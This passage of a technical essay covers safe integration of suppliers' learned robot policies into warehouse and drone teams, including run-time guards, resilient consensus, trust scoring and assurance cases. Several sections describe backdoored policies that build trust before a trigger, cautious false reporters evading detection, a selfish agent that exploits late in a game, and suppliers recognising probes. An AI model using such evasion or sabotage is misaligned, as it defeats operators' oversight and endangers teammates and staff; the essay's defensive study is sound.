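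Even a perfect learner can fail when it first meets a new teammate. Wang, Rahman and colleagues give the example of two agents that must pick different objects at the same moment. If some teammates always take the first object and others always take the second, no single policy can choose correctly with both. The operator could use these methods to make policy A more adaptable but can't use them to retrain hosted policy D, and would still have to test A with each replacement.

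### Cars that follow well in pairs

Testing pairs isn't always enough either. One example is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance behind the one in front. It is conventional control software, not a learned policy, but manufacturers don't publish how it works, so it is just as opaque to other road users.

Engineers call a line of cars string stable if a disturbance shrinks as it passes from car to car. Suppose instead that each car brakes 5% harder than the one ahead, so that it loses 5% more speed. After ten followers, the drop in speed has grown by a factor of

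1.05¹⁰ = 1.63

or 63%. A driver in the second car would hardly notice the extra 5%.

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested the systems on seven 2018 car models from two makes over more than 1,200 miles. They had no access to the software, so they recorded how each car followed a lead car and fitted a simple model to the data. All seven systems were string unstable at both their shortest and longest following distances.

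The researchers then lined up seven identical cars behind a lead car travelling at 50 miles per hour. When the lead car slowed by 6 miles per hour, the last car slowed by 25, and its cruise control switched off because its speed had fallen below the system's minimum. The drop in speed grew by an average of about 23% per car. At the same rate, if the first of eight warehouse robots slowed from 2 metres per second to 1.5, the last would stop.

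These cars were all the same model, so clashing conventions did not cause the failure. Each car did its job, and the problem appeared only in a long enough line. The fitted model also predicted a speed drop of 21 miles per hour when the actual drop was 25, so an integrator who extrapolates from tests of two robots may underestimate the problem.

Mixing manufacturers doesn't reliably help. Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, review an experiment with five cars from four manufacturers that also showed clear instability. They attribute the instability to slow responses, which result from manufacturers putting each driver's comfort first. But replacing one member's policy can also make a group more stable. In another experiment they review, 21 cars drove around a circular track and formed stop-and-go waves, which became noticeably weaker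 after one car switched on a controller that kept a long gap.

### The drone that changed software in flight

The US Air Force has made replaceable autonomy software a design goal for its uncrewed Collaborative Combat Aircraft. On 24 February 2026, one of these aircraft, Anduril's YFQ-44A, used two companies' software in a single flight. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*, the drone took off and flew itself to a set point, where Shield AI's Hivemind took over and completed a series of planned tests. The drone then switched to Anduril's Lattice, which completed the same tests before the drone landed.

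The swap relied on A-GRA, the government-owned interface that separates mission software from flight-safety software. The mission software decides how to carry out a human pilot's instructions, and any compliant version should be able to connect to any compliant aircraft. Only the mission software changed in February, between two sets of tests.

It is unclear how much of this software is learned. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight* describes Hivemind and Sidekick, a rival product from RTX subsidiary Collins Aerospace, as artificial intelligence that can learn to fly different aircraft. It doesn't say which decisions trained networks make and which follow rules that engineers wrote. The flight is therefore good evidence about swapping software modules but weaker evidence about swapping learned policies.

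Companies were still competing to supply the mission software when the Air Force bought the aircraft in June. *Air Force picks General Atomics, Anduril to build first CCA drone wingmen* (Mehta and Marrow, 2026) names Anduril, Shield AI and Collins as the companies continuing in the competition. In February, the Air Force had not been considering Anduril's Lattice software for this first group of aircraft, so Anduril's inclusion was a change. *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts* (Ryan, 2026) instead reports that the service selected six companies for mission software, so the two articles may refer to different awards.

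Tests of teamwork came later. In September, *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) reported plans to try the drones alongside crewed aircraft in an exercise called Emerald Flag. In November, Hivemind flew several of the drones in formation for the first time, according to *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026). General Atomics' aircraft has since completed a live-fire test, and *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (DefenseScoop, 2026) mentions another validation event due in December.

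### What a shared interface guarantees

An interface fixes which histories h a policy can receive and which actions a it can return, but not π(a | h), which describes how the policy chooses an action given a history. Policies A and C could both meet the same interface standard and still block each other in the aisle.

A good interface still guarantees that the new module can read the sensors and that its commands reach the motors. With A-GRA's separation, a supplier can also update its module without changing the software that keeps the aircraft in the air. In a warehouse, a similar separation might stop A and C from colliding. They would then stand facing each other and block the aisle, which is safer but still a failure of the team.

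Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the Air Force unit that experiments with the drones, noted that the competing modules are neither the same nor completely equal. Brigadier General David Epperson, who commands the Air Force Warfare Center, expects to learn how changes to the mission software affect the human pilots who direct the drones and the training they need. A learned teammate may also need retraining when the software changes, because it can't learn about the changes from documentation as a pilot can.

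### Replacing a policy in stages

Suppose the warehouse runs A on five robots and C on three, and C's supplier releases a new version, C2. The operator can catch different problems at each stage of the replacement, and the checks that take the least effort come first.

The operator first checks the interface by confirming that C2 uses the same sensors, units, coordinates and timing as C, then replaying recorded messages to see whether C2 returns valid actions. Suppose C gives speeds in metres per second and C2 gives them as a fraction of the robot's top speed, which is 2 metres per second. A command of 1.0 then means 1 metre per second from C and 2 from C2. The value is valid in either unit, so the operator can find the error only by checking what it means. The operator should also ask the supplier about any known conventions, such as which robot gives way at junctions. Where possible, it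 should remove the need for a convention, for example by making narrow aisles one-way.

Next, the operator fills in a cross-play matrix in a simulator. The invented results below show the share of junction meetings that go well.

| | A | C | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 97% | 88% |
| C | 97% | 99% | 90% |
| C2 | 88% | 90% | 99.5% |

C2 is the best policy in the table when it meets another copy of itself, but a team of five As and three Cs has 10 pairs of As, 3 pairs of Cs and 15 mixed pairs. If all pairs meet equally often, the failure rate rises from 2.1% of meetings in the old team to 6.8% in the new one. The operator should reject C2 at this point, or retrain A with it and start again.

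Even if the matrix looks good, the operator has to test whole teams, because tests of two robots would miss a disturbance that grows along a queue. The tests described earlier for mixes of policies apply here, including to the temporary mixes during the changeover. If the operator switches the robots one at a time, the warehouse will first have five As, two Cs and one C2, then five As, one C and two C2s. Switching all three at once avoids these mixes but exposes the whole warehouse to any fault the tests missed.

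In shadow running, C2 receives live observations from a robot that C is still driving. The operator records C2's chosen actions but doesn't send them to the motors. This reveals slow responses, software crashes and clear differences of convention, such as C2 choosing right where C goes left. One robot has about ten of the team's 40 meetings an hour. After 30 hours without a disagreement about which side to take, the operator can be 95% confident that C and C2 disagree on this in fewer than 1 meeting in 100.

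Shadow running can't show how the other robots would respond to C2, because they are responding to C. C2 also receives a history that C's actions produced. Once C2 would have chosen a different action from C, the comparison gives little evidence of what C2 would have done next.

The operator should therefore put C2 on one robot first, after confirming that the robot has loaded the version that passed the tests. The robot should be parked and empty during the change, since a policy that takes over halfway through a junction lacks the history it would normally use. The robot can start at low speed in a quiet part of the warehouse, then take on loads and busier aisles. Jensen describes a similar approach to the Air Force's drones, which he compares to student pilots. They first have to stay in their own airspace and avoid other aircraft, and they get harder tasks as confidence grows.

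During this stage, the operator should watch the other seven robots as closely as the new one, because C2 may deliver more crates by making its teammates wait. The operator needs to run each version for roughly 100 hours to have an 80% chance of noticing a fall of two crates an hour in the team's deliveries, if the hourly total typically varies by about five crates around the average of 96.

Before the trial starts, the operator should decide which conditions would make it return to the old version, because at that point nobody has a reason to explain away a bad result. In the warehouse, these might be any contact between robots, two blocked aisles in one shift, or an hour with fewer than 80 deliveries. The old version also has to remain available. For C, this means keeping the accepted files on the robot. If the operator were replacing hosted policy D, the supplier would have to agree to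 keep serving the old version throughout the trial.

Switching back from C2 to C is also a replacement. If the operator has retrained A to work with C2, restoring C alone produces a team that nobody has tested. The operator should keep the version of A that was used with C and restore the two together.

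## Limiting harm while the team is operating

No test or inspection can rule out every hidden fault in a policy, so the operator also has to limit what a bad policy can do while the robots are operating. Each robot can carry a run-time guard, a simple component that can override the policy's actions and that the operator checks separately. The team needs further protection, because a robot that never hits anything can still mislead or delay the others.

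### A simple controller that can take over

A robot's run-time guard can respond to a dangerous action without identifying whether it comes from a backdoor, a clash of conventions or careless training. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) introduces such guards with a rescue from May 2016. A student pilot passed out during a tight turn in an F-16, and the jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A system called Auto GCAS predicted a crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up, without needing to determine why the jet was diving. The jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

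The best-known design is the Simplex architecture. It has an untrusted main controller (here, the supplied policy), a simple backup controller, a monitor and a switch. The monitor predicts the state that the policy's next action would lead to, and the switch applies this rule:

use the policy's action if the predicted state is safe; otherwise use the backup's action

A state is safe here only if the backup could prevent harm from then on. A robot moving at 2 metres per second towards a shelf half a metre away is already in an unsafe state, because its brakes can no longer prevent a collision. The guard has to act before the robot gets into such a state.

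The guarantee holds whatever the policy does, so the operator doesn't have to verify the guard again after every update from a supplier. But the guarantee depends on an accurate model of the robot, including its brakes.

The international standards body ASTM sets out this arrangement for drones in *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), better known as F3269. Besides a monitor, a switch and a recovery function, the standard calls for an input manager, which handles the data that the other parts use. The standard allows an untrusted component whose source code is unavailable, and the maker can upgrade that component after certification with few changes to the approval. The guard's parts must still meet the level of assurance that the safety assessment requires.

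F3269 doesn't apply to warehouses, but an operator can copy its structure. Upgrades are easier to approve only with respect to the hazards that the guard controls, so a new version of policy C still has to go through the team tests.

### Stopping distances in the warehouse

Suppose a warehouse robot travels at 2 metres per second, takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 2 metres per second squared. It stops in

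2 × 0.2 + 2² / (2 × 2) = 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 metres

Two such robots that meet head-on need 2.8 metres between them to stop in time if both brake. If one brakes at that distance and the other keeps going, they collide about 0.8 seconds later at a closing speed of roughly 2.8 metres per second. A longer gap wouldn't prevent the collision, because the moving robot would eventually run into the stationary one.

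Each robot's guard must therefore work independently of either robot's supplied policy. It needs its own distance sensor and direct control of the brakes. If the guard relied on policy B's vision network to measure distances, a backdoor in B could disable the guard. A guard that relied on position messages from the other robot would have a similar weakness.

The operator can't install a guard on the haulage firm's robot, but it can require the firm to fit one, or it can keep that robot in a separate part of the loading bay. Slowing the warehouse's own robots to 0.5 metres per second lets them stop in about 16 centimetres, but doesn't prevent the haulage firm's robot from hitting them.

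The guard's settings should allow for bad conditions. On a wet floor that halves the braking force, each robot needs 2.4 metres to stop, so a guard that waits until two robots heading towards each other are 2.8 metres apart acts too late. At a blind corner where two robots cannot detect each other until they are 1 metre apart, both have to approach at no more than about 1 metre per second.

This caution slows the team slightly. A delivery normally takes a robot five minutes. If the robot passes ten blind corners on each delivery and slowing down adds two seconds at each, the team delivers 90 crates an hour instead of 96.

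### Barrier functions and shields

A Simplex guard does nothing until the last safe moment and then brakes hard. A control barrier function allows a gentler response. It is a number h that measures the remaining safety margin and reaches zero at the edge of the safe region. For a robot approaching a fixed obstacle,

h = d − 0.4 − v²/4

where d is the distance to the obstacle in metres and v is the robot's speed. The 0.4 is the distance that the robot covers at top speed before the brakes act. The guard permits only actions for which

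rate of change of h ≥ −αh

where α sets how quickly the robot may use up its margin. If α is 1 per second, a robot at top speed must choose an acceleration of at most h − 2. It can't speed up any more at 3.4 metres from the obstacle. It has to brake at 1 metre per second squared or harder at 2.4 metres, and at full force at 1.4 metres. Among the permitted actions, the guard picks the one closest to what the policy chose.

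Hobbs and colleagues give two requirements for such a guard. Obeying the condition must keep the robot in the safe region, and the robot must have at least one action that obeys the condition in every state in that region. On the wet floor, the second requirement fails at 1.4 metres because the brakes can't deliver the necessary force. They also list the Robotarium, a swarm of robots that people can use remotely, among the systems with this type of guard.

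Reinforcement-learning researchers often call a guard used during training a shield. A shield typically blocks any action that might leave the robot unable to keep a written rule. A policy trained with a shield may never have learned to avoid the danger itself, so the operator should find out whether the supplier used one.

| Guard | Condition it enforces | How it intervenes | Warehouse example |
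|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | The backup can keep the robot safe from the next state onwards | Switches to the backup | Full braking 1.4 metres from a shelf |
| Control barrier function | The safety margin shrinks no faster than its size allows | Makes the smallest sufficient change | Gradual braking from 3.4 metres |
| Shield | Some way of keeping a written rule remains | Blocks the forbidden actions | No entry to a narrow aisle while a robot is coming the other way |

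### False alarms and repeated interventions

Operators may turn off a guard that intervenes too often. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary climb by the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) would probably make pilots turn it off. Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, and aimed for the system to act only in the last 1.5 seconds before recovery became impossible.

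If the guards on eight robots each make ten checks a second, they make 288,000 checks an hour. If 1 in 100,000 checks gives a false alarm, the team makes about three unnecessary stops an hour. The operator can reduce the safety margins to get fewer false alarms, but the guards then miss more real dangers.

The operator must also decide when the policy gets control back. An unlatched guard returns control as soon as the danger passes, so a malicious policy could repeatedly drive at the same shelf until the guard stops it. A latched guard keeps control until another condition is met, such as staff approval. A warehouse might return control after the first intervention and take the robot out of service after the third in an hour. It should log every intervention, because a policy that needs frequent correction is probably faulty.

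### When a hosted policy stops responding

The guard on a robot running policy D should treat a long gap between actions from D's servers as a failure. If actions normally arrive within 150 milliseconds, the robot travels 30 centimetres before the guard detects that one is missing, and another 1.4 metres while it stops.

Stopping prevents a collision but may leave the robot blocking an aisle. A better fallback is a short plan, stored on the robot, that takes it to the nearest gap between shelves. The guard accepts a new action from D only if it can also find a safe plan starting from where that action leads. If it can't, or if D stops sending actions, the robot follows the last plan that passed the check.

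*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that run-time checks of this kind can replace advance verification of the backup controller. The backup can then be a controller that is useful but hard to verify, such as a neural network. In one case study, neural networks prevented collisions within groups of F-16s even though the controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands.

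Once the robot has parked, policy A can take over from a standstill. If the warehouse was running A on five robots and D on three, it then runs A on all eight, which is one of the 20 mixes it has already tested. Until A takes over, the team loses at least the 36 crates an hour that the three robots would have delivered.

Some failures need help from outside the robot. *Federated Single-Agent Robotics* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a fleet design in which each robot first tries to recover by itself within a fixed time and number of attempts. If that fails, it turns to another robot, then to the fleet's software, and finally to a person. This order suits a warehouse because braking can't wait for a network connection, whereas clearing a blocked aisle usually can.

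### Checking plans before the robot moves

When a language model writes a robot's plan in words, a second model can look for harmful steps before the robot starts. In *PROTEA*, Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026) tested this on household plans. They started with 750 ordinary plans and created harmful versions by inserting 91 dangerous behaviours, such as pouring detergent into a glass and later emptying the glass into a coffee maker.

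In the simplest method, the checking model reads the whole plan at once. PROTEA instead leaves out irrelevant objects, checks one action at a time and records how each action changes the room. The table shows the results for three of the six models tested.

| Checking model | Harmful plans caught, whole plan | Alarms that were correct, whole plan | Harmful plans caught, PROTEA | Alarms that were correct, PROTEA | Average time per plan, PROTEA |
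|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 90.2% | 92.4% | 80.7% | 25 seconds |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 96.3% | 85.6% | 75.4% | 72 seconds |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 92.9% | 94.6% | 68.9% | 204 seconds |

With these models, PROTEA caught no more harmful plans than the simple method and raised more false alarms. The models often flagged innocent actions, such as walking towards a bin, when given them in isolation. PROTEA helped the other three models, which had caught only 51% to 79% of harmful plans with the simple method. All six models are now old, so current ones may well do better.

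Harmful plans are rarer in ordinary use than in the test set, so a much larger share of alarms would be false, as with scanners for backdoors. Even the shortest delay, 25 seconds before each five-minute delivery, would cut the team's output from 96 crates an hour to about 89. The team can avoid most of that loss if the model checks each robot's next plan during its current delivery.

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) introduced RoboGuard, which relies less on a model's judgement of each plan. A trusted language model uses general safety rules and a map of the robot's surroundings to write precise rules for that place. A conventional program then changes the proposed plan as little as possible to satisfy those rules. The trusted model never reads the user's request, so it is harder to manipulate.

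In tests with requests designed to make the robot misbehave, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92% to below 2.5%. Those tests didn't include backdoors. RoboGuard might still help against them, because it checks the plan whatever caused the problem, but only if its rules cover the harm.

A plan checker can't protect a robot whose policy, like RT-2, writes no plan. It also misses tampering that happens after planning, as in the *Robot Collapse* attack. The robot therefore also needs a guard on its movements.

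### Agreeing on a number when one robot gives a false one

Robots often need to agree on a value, such as where to meet or when an aisle will be free. Usually, each robot repeatedly replaces its own value with an average of that value and those it receives from its neighbours. *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) points out that a single robot ignoring this procedure can shift the whole team's values by any amount.

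Trimmed averaging limits this influence. The standard version, W-MSR (weighted mean-subsequence-reduced), has a setting F for the number of bad neighbours each robot should tolerate. At every step, a robot discards up to F of the highest values above its own and up to F of the lowest values below its own. It then averages the rest with its own value.

Suppose a robot with the value 11 receives 10, 12, 13 and 100. A plain average of all five values is 29.2. With F set to 1, the robot discards 100 and 10, and the average of 11, 12 and 13 is 12. The four plausible values average 11.5, so trimming removes nearly all of the error, although it also discards one legitimate value, 10.

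*Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) shows that W-MSR guarantees the honest robots will agree on a value between their lowest and highest starting values if the network is (2F + 1)-robust. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of robots, at least one group has a member with r or more neighbours outside that group.

Having many links doesn't guarantee agreement when robots discard extreme values. Suppose four robots in the loading bay all hear one another, as do four at the packing stations, and each robot also hears one member of the other group, so every robot has four neighbours. If the loading-bay robots start at 10 and the packing robots at 20, each robot hears one outside value and discards it as extreme, so the groups never agree even though every robot is honest.

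If all eight robots hear one another, the network is 4-robust. That satisfies the condition for tolerating one bad robot, which requires 3-robustness, but not for tolerating two, which requires 5-robustness. A bad robot does less damage if it has to broadcast the same value to everyone. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) gives a weaker condition for that case, under which eight robots in full contact can tolerate three bad ones. This is a good reason to have robots broadcast their values instead of sending separate messages.

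If shelves block radio signals, a network may not meet either condition. A robot in a queue that receives values only from the robots in front and behind may discard both and never change its own. *Competition-Based Resilience in Distributed Quadratic Optimization* (2022) also notes that checking large networks takes too much computing. Eight robots form 3,025 pairs of groups, which a computer can check almost instantly, but 100 robots form about 2.6 × 10⁴⁷ pairs. The links also change as robots move, so an operator should check the links in the places where the robots will work.

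Trimmed averaging protects the numbers a team agrees on, but it doesn't control how the robots physically behave. For example, it can keep one robot from misleading the others about when an aisle will be free, but it can't keep that robot from blocking the aisle.

### Learning to work with hidden bad members

Operators could instead train policies to account for teammates that misbehave. In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (2024), Simin Li and colleagues did this by giving each agent a hidden type and a starting estimate of how likely each type is. According to Sun and Wang's *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026), Li and colleagues proved that a robust equilibrium exists and that their training method eventually converges. An equilibrium is a set of policies that no agent can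 improve on by changing its own.

Sun and Wang's own paper, from August 2026, assumes less. A central policy plans an action for every agent, and an unknown group of bad members may replace their own actions after seeing the plan. The learner sees the plan, the state of the world and the team's reward, but not which agents disobeyed or what they did instead. The aim is to find the policy with the best guaranteed result:

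guaranteed result of a policy = its expected reward against the most harmful replacements

A team may need to choose its plans at random to get the best guaranteed result, but only if its bad members can't see the plan before they act. A warehouse might therefore benefit from unpredictable patrol or delivery routes, provided that suspect robots don't receive everyone's routes in advance.

The paper also proves a limit on what a team can learn from experience. Suppose a bad robot behaves in exactly the same mild way in two warehouses, but if it did its worst, plan X would be disastrous in the first and plan Y in the second. The records from the two warehouses are identical, so no learning method can determine which plan to avoid. A long run of good results is therefore little evidence of how badly a hidden saboteur could hurt the team.

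Sun and Wang give a method whose average loss shrinks over time even if the attacker always does its worst, but the result is theoretical. The upper bound on the loss grows with the number of possible joint actions, and eight robots with five moves each have 390,625. Even with ten steps per episode and only 100 states of the world, the bound is too loose to be useful until after more than five quadrillion episodes. The method might work faster in practice, but the proof doesn't guarantee that for a team of this size.

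### Deciding which robots to believe

An operator might prefer to identify the bad members and ignore them. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Who to Trust in Multi-Robot Systems*, published a method for this in October 2026. Each robot broadcasts its position and the objects it detects, and a central program looks for contradictions. If one robot reports a box that another should be able to see but doesn't report, at least one of them may be wrong. A neural network combines many such comparisons into a score s between 0 and 1 for each robot at each step. The program then updates two totals, which both start at 1:

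α increases by s, β increases by 1 − s, and trust = α / (α + β)

The program keeps a robot if its trust score is at least 0.5. The table shows simulation results. The first four rows are for teams of 5 to 20 robots, and the last is for a more realistic simulated warehouse with five four-legged robots, two of them bad. In every row, the bad robots chose their false reports by calculating the harm against the risk of being contradicted.

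| Setting | Share of all robots that were honest | Share of kept robots that were honest (precision) | Share of honest robots kept (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive attack | 85.1% | 98.8% | 93.8% |
| Moderate attack | 85.1% | 96.0% | 92.9% |
| Cautious attack | 85.1% | 86.5% | 92.5% |
| 40% to 50% of robots bad | 62.1% | 89.1% | 85.9% |
| Simulated warehouse | 60.0% | 92.5% | 92.0% |

The method is very good at finding aggressive attackers but almost useless at finding cautious ones, which give false reports mainly when other robots are unlikely to contradict them. It can still reject many of the cautious attackers' false reports, and under that attack it raised the share of accepted objects that were real from 88.3% to 97.0%. Judging each report may therefore be more useful than judging each robot.

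A recall of 93.8% means the program wrongly excludes 6.2% of honest robots. If seven of the warehouse's eight robots are honest and these errors are independent, the program has about a 36% chance of excluding at least one honest robot. Each excluded robot reduces the team's output by 12 crates an hour. The operator could reduce this loss by ignoring a distrusted robot's reports but letting it carry crates at low speed, with its guard still active.

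Another problem is that a policy with a backdoor can build up trust before the trigger appears. Suppose a robot scores 0.9 on each of 90 steps, which gives it a trust of 0.89, and then starts to send false reports that score 0.1. Its trust takes another 91 steps to fall below 0.5. Giving recent evidence more weight would make trust fall faster, but honest robots would also be more likely to be excluded after a brief sensor fault.

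The method assumes that every robot's stated position is genuine and that only its reports of objects may be false. It doesn't detect a robot that reports accurately but drives badly.

Excluding a robot may not stop it at once. In Qin and colleagues' fleet design, withdrawing trust takes effect at the next request and doesn't interrupt a task in progress. On a five-minute delivery, a bad robot could carry on for almost five minutes. The operator needs a separate emergency stop that works immediately.

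### When one supplier's policy runs on several robots

Most of these defences assume that only a few robots are bad, but that assumption is less likely to hold when several run the same policy. If three robots with unrelated faults each had a 1% chance of failing during a shift, all three would fail in the same shift about once in a million shifts. If they run the same copy of policy B and a trigger reaches all three, they can all fail at once.

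This can defeat trimmed averaging. Suppose the robot at 11 now receives 10, 12 and three values of 100, with each 100 coming from a robot running B. If it trims one value on each side, the average of the rest, including its own value, is 55.75. Trimming up to three on each side gives 11.5, but the robots then need far more links to guarantee agreement.

The operator should therefore set F according to how many robots share a policy. If the network can tolerate only one bad robot, B should run on only one robot. Using several suppliers helps less if their policies come from the same base model, so the operator should check the records of how each policy was made.

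This conflicts with the earlier rule of keeping at least five robots on policy A, because a fault in A could affect most of the team. The operator can't rely on trimming or trust scores when most members are wrong. The rule probably still makes sense if the operator knows much more about A than about the alternatives. A warehouse that needs to keep working through a fault in A could hold a different, tested policy in reserve.

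All eight robots also share the guard software, so a single error in it could affect the whole team. This is one reason to keep it simple enough to verify. The software shouldn't come from the supplier of any policy it guards. Likewise, a plan checker is less likely to miss the planner's errors if the two use different models.

### Harm that breaks no rule

A robot can stay within the limits its guard enforces and still damage the team's work. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing guards mainly deal with local dangers such as collisions and leaving the road. Its framework instead checks whether a command leaves the vehicle able to complete its mission, including reaching its checkpoints within the remaining budget. A warehouse guard could similarly reject a route that would leave a robot without enough charge to finish its delivery.

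Selfish behaviour is harder to define as a violation. Suppose the operator's robots give way at the loading dock to whichever robot has used it least, but the haulage firm's robot always claims the dock. That robot can take every slot without ever colliding with another.

Savcı (2026), in *Learning to Contest*, studied this with a simple game in which six agents repeatedly choose whether to claim a resource. A lone claimer gets all of it. If two or more claim it, a fraction c goes to waste and they share the rest. When a selfish agent claims every time, a teammate that also claims gets

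(1 − c) / 2

instead of nothing. If half of the resource goes to waste, for example, each of the two gets a quarter. Contesting the claim therefore pays unless everything goes to waste.

Savcı trained a team to share when everyone was fair and to contest claims when someone was selfish. A selfish agent trained to exploit this team got 1.2 to 1.5 times its fair share, compared with six times against a team trained with a standard fairness objective. With no selfish agent present, the new team wasted at most about 2% of the resource.

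The selfish agent also learned to behave well for the first three-quarters of each game and make most of its claims in the last quarter, when the team had little time to respond. An operator who watched only the start of a shift could miss behaviour like this.

The defence was weaker against an agent that claimed every time regardless of the response, especially when contests wasted most of the resource. Two robots that block each other at the dock waste all of it, so contesting gains the team nothing. An operator that controls the dock can more simply assign slots centrally and keep the gate closed to any robot whose turn it isn't.

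## Dividing responsibility and arguing that the team is safe enough

An assurance case is a written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts with a claim, such as "these robots won't injure anyone in this warehouse". The argument divides that claim into smaller ones, each narrow enough to support with evidence such as a test result, a calculation or a signed record. A reader who doubts the conclusion can look for the step that fails.

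A safety case can look complete and still be worthless. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the contractor responsible for most of the safety case had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, without making this clear to the customer. Many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for decades. An integrator that has run policy B for a year without trouble could easily make the same assumption.

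The survey *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) argues that such claims apply only to a particular configuration, set of tasks, environment and set of evidence. The warehouse's case must therefore state the version of each policy, how many robots run it and which aisles they may enter.

### A short case for the warehouse

Suppose the operator, who is also the integrator, wants to run policy A on five robots and hosted policy D on three, in aisles closed to outside robots. The top claim is that this team is acceptably safe for the staff and delivers at least 80 crates an hour.

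| Supporting claim | Evidence | Who provides it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Each robot can stop for any person or shelf its guard detects in time, whatever its policy does | Analysis of the guard; brake tests on wet and dry floors | Integrator | A person may step out too close to the robot |
| 2. A robot running D parks safely if its connection fails | Tests that cut the connection during deliveries | Integrator | The tests can't cover every location |
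| 3. This mix fails less than once in 10,000 hours of ordinary work | 29,956 simulated hours without a failure, plus trials on the real floor | Integrator | The simulator may differ from the warehouse |
| 4. D is still the version that the integrator tested | A pinned version, with attestation if available; repeated probes | Supplier and integrator | A dishonest supplier could recognise the probes |
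| 5. Nobody tampered with D's training | Training records | Supplier | The integrator can't check that they are complete |
| 6. D has no well-hidden trigger that makes it obstruct or mislead its teammates | None | Nobody | The whole claim is unsupported |

The integrator could search D for simple triggers, but finding none wouldn't support claim 6, which also covers well-hidden triggers. The integrator can still argue that people are safe, because claims 1 and 2 don't depend on how D behaves. The target of 80 crates an hour does, so the integrator should split the top claim into one about safety and one about delivery, and state beside the delivery target that it holds only if D has no trigger. The operator can limit the loss by switching the three robots to A, so the case should include evidence of how quickly staff would notice a problem and make the switch.

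Claims 1 and 2 don't cover every danger to people either. A robot can endanger people without touching them by parking across a fire exit, so the case needs another claim, perhaps that the fleet software keeps robots away from exits. The same survey points out that an immediate stop can be dangerous when a robot is balancing or carrying a load. The brake tests should therefore include the tallest stack of crates the robots will carry.

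### What a supplier can promise about teamwork

D's supplier can't promise that D will work well in all conditions, so any useful promise is conditional. Engineers write such promises as assume-guarantee contracts:

if E holds, then G holds

where E is what the component assumes about its environment and G is what it guarantees in return. To combine two components, the integrator has to show that each one's guarantee satisfies the other's assumptions:

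G₁ implies E₂, and G₂ implies E₁

Two robots' guarantees can rely on each other without circularity if what each robot guarantees now depends only on what the other has done up to the previous moment. Then, if both start safely, both are safe at the next step and at every step after that.

This reasoning works for promises that something bad will never happen, but it can fail for promises that something good will eventually happen. For example, if two robots meet in an aisle and each guarantees to move once the other has moved, both can stand still forever without breaking their contracts.

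ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, has a similar arrangement called a safety element out of context. For example, a chip maker can develop a processor for brake controllers without knowing which car will use it. The chip maker writes down its assumptions about the car, such as the voltage and the presence of a separate circuit that detects software crashes. The carmaker then checks these assumptions and, if one is false, has to change the design or show that the difference is harmless.

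Voltage is easy to state and measure, but a learned policy also depends on how its teammates behave. Let T be the set of teammates that D's supplier tested, and x the lowest acceptable score. The supplier can promise that

J(D, teammates) ≥ x for all teammates in T

but the warehouse's policy A isn't in T, because the supplier has never seen it. Like the Hanabi agents' self-play scores, the supplier's promise could be true and still tell the warehouse almost nothing about how D will work with A.

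The operator could send A to D's supplier for testing, but every change to either policy would require new tests. A more practical contract replaces "teammates like ours" with conditions that the integrator can enforce. For example, it might require every robot to broadcast its position ten times a second and never to reverse in a narrow aisle. The supplier can then train and test D with many teammates that meet these conditions. These tests provide better evidence, but not proof, because the supplier can test only some of the countless policies that meet the conditions.

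Imani and Lan (2026), in *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy*, argue that assurance should move from the single agent to the team, because a group of drones can fail even when each drone works correctly given its own information. Their paper concerns intelligent adversaries and presents no experiments, but the argument also applies to two benign policies that pass on opposite sides.

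### What the safety guidance asks

AMLAS, guidance from the University of York, helps developers build an assurance case for a machine-learning component. Its six stages cover the component's role, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. For policy A, the operator can produce evidence for all six. For policy D, the supplier holds the evidence about data and training, so it has to share that evidence or write that part of the case. AMLAS covers a single component within its system in detail, but it doesn't give a method for several learned components that adapt to one another.

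UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case and lists topics that the case must address. It has a chapter on tools, off-the-shelf components and legacy components, so an integrator can't leave a bought-in policy out of the argument. It also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements taken during operation that show whether the case's claims still hold. In the warehouse, these might include the number of guard interventions per shift and the results of D's probes. UL 4600 centres on one product and treats other machines mainly as part of that product's surroundings.

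ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the car industry's safety standards to AI in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements, data, the assurance argument, monitoring in use and confidence in development tools. A carmaker can combine it with ISO 26262's rules for dividing work with suppliers. ISO/PAS 8800 also offers no established way to show that several suppliers' learned policies are safe together, so the integrator has to supply that evidence from its own tests of the team.

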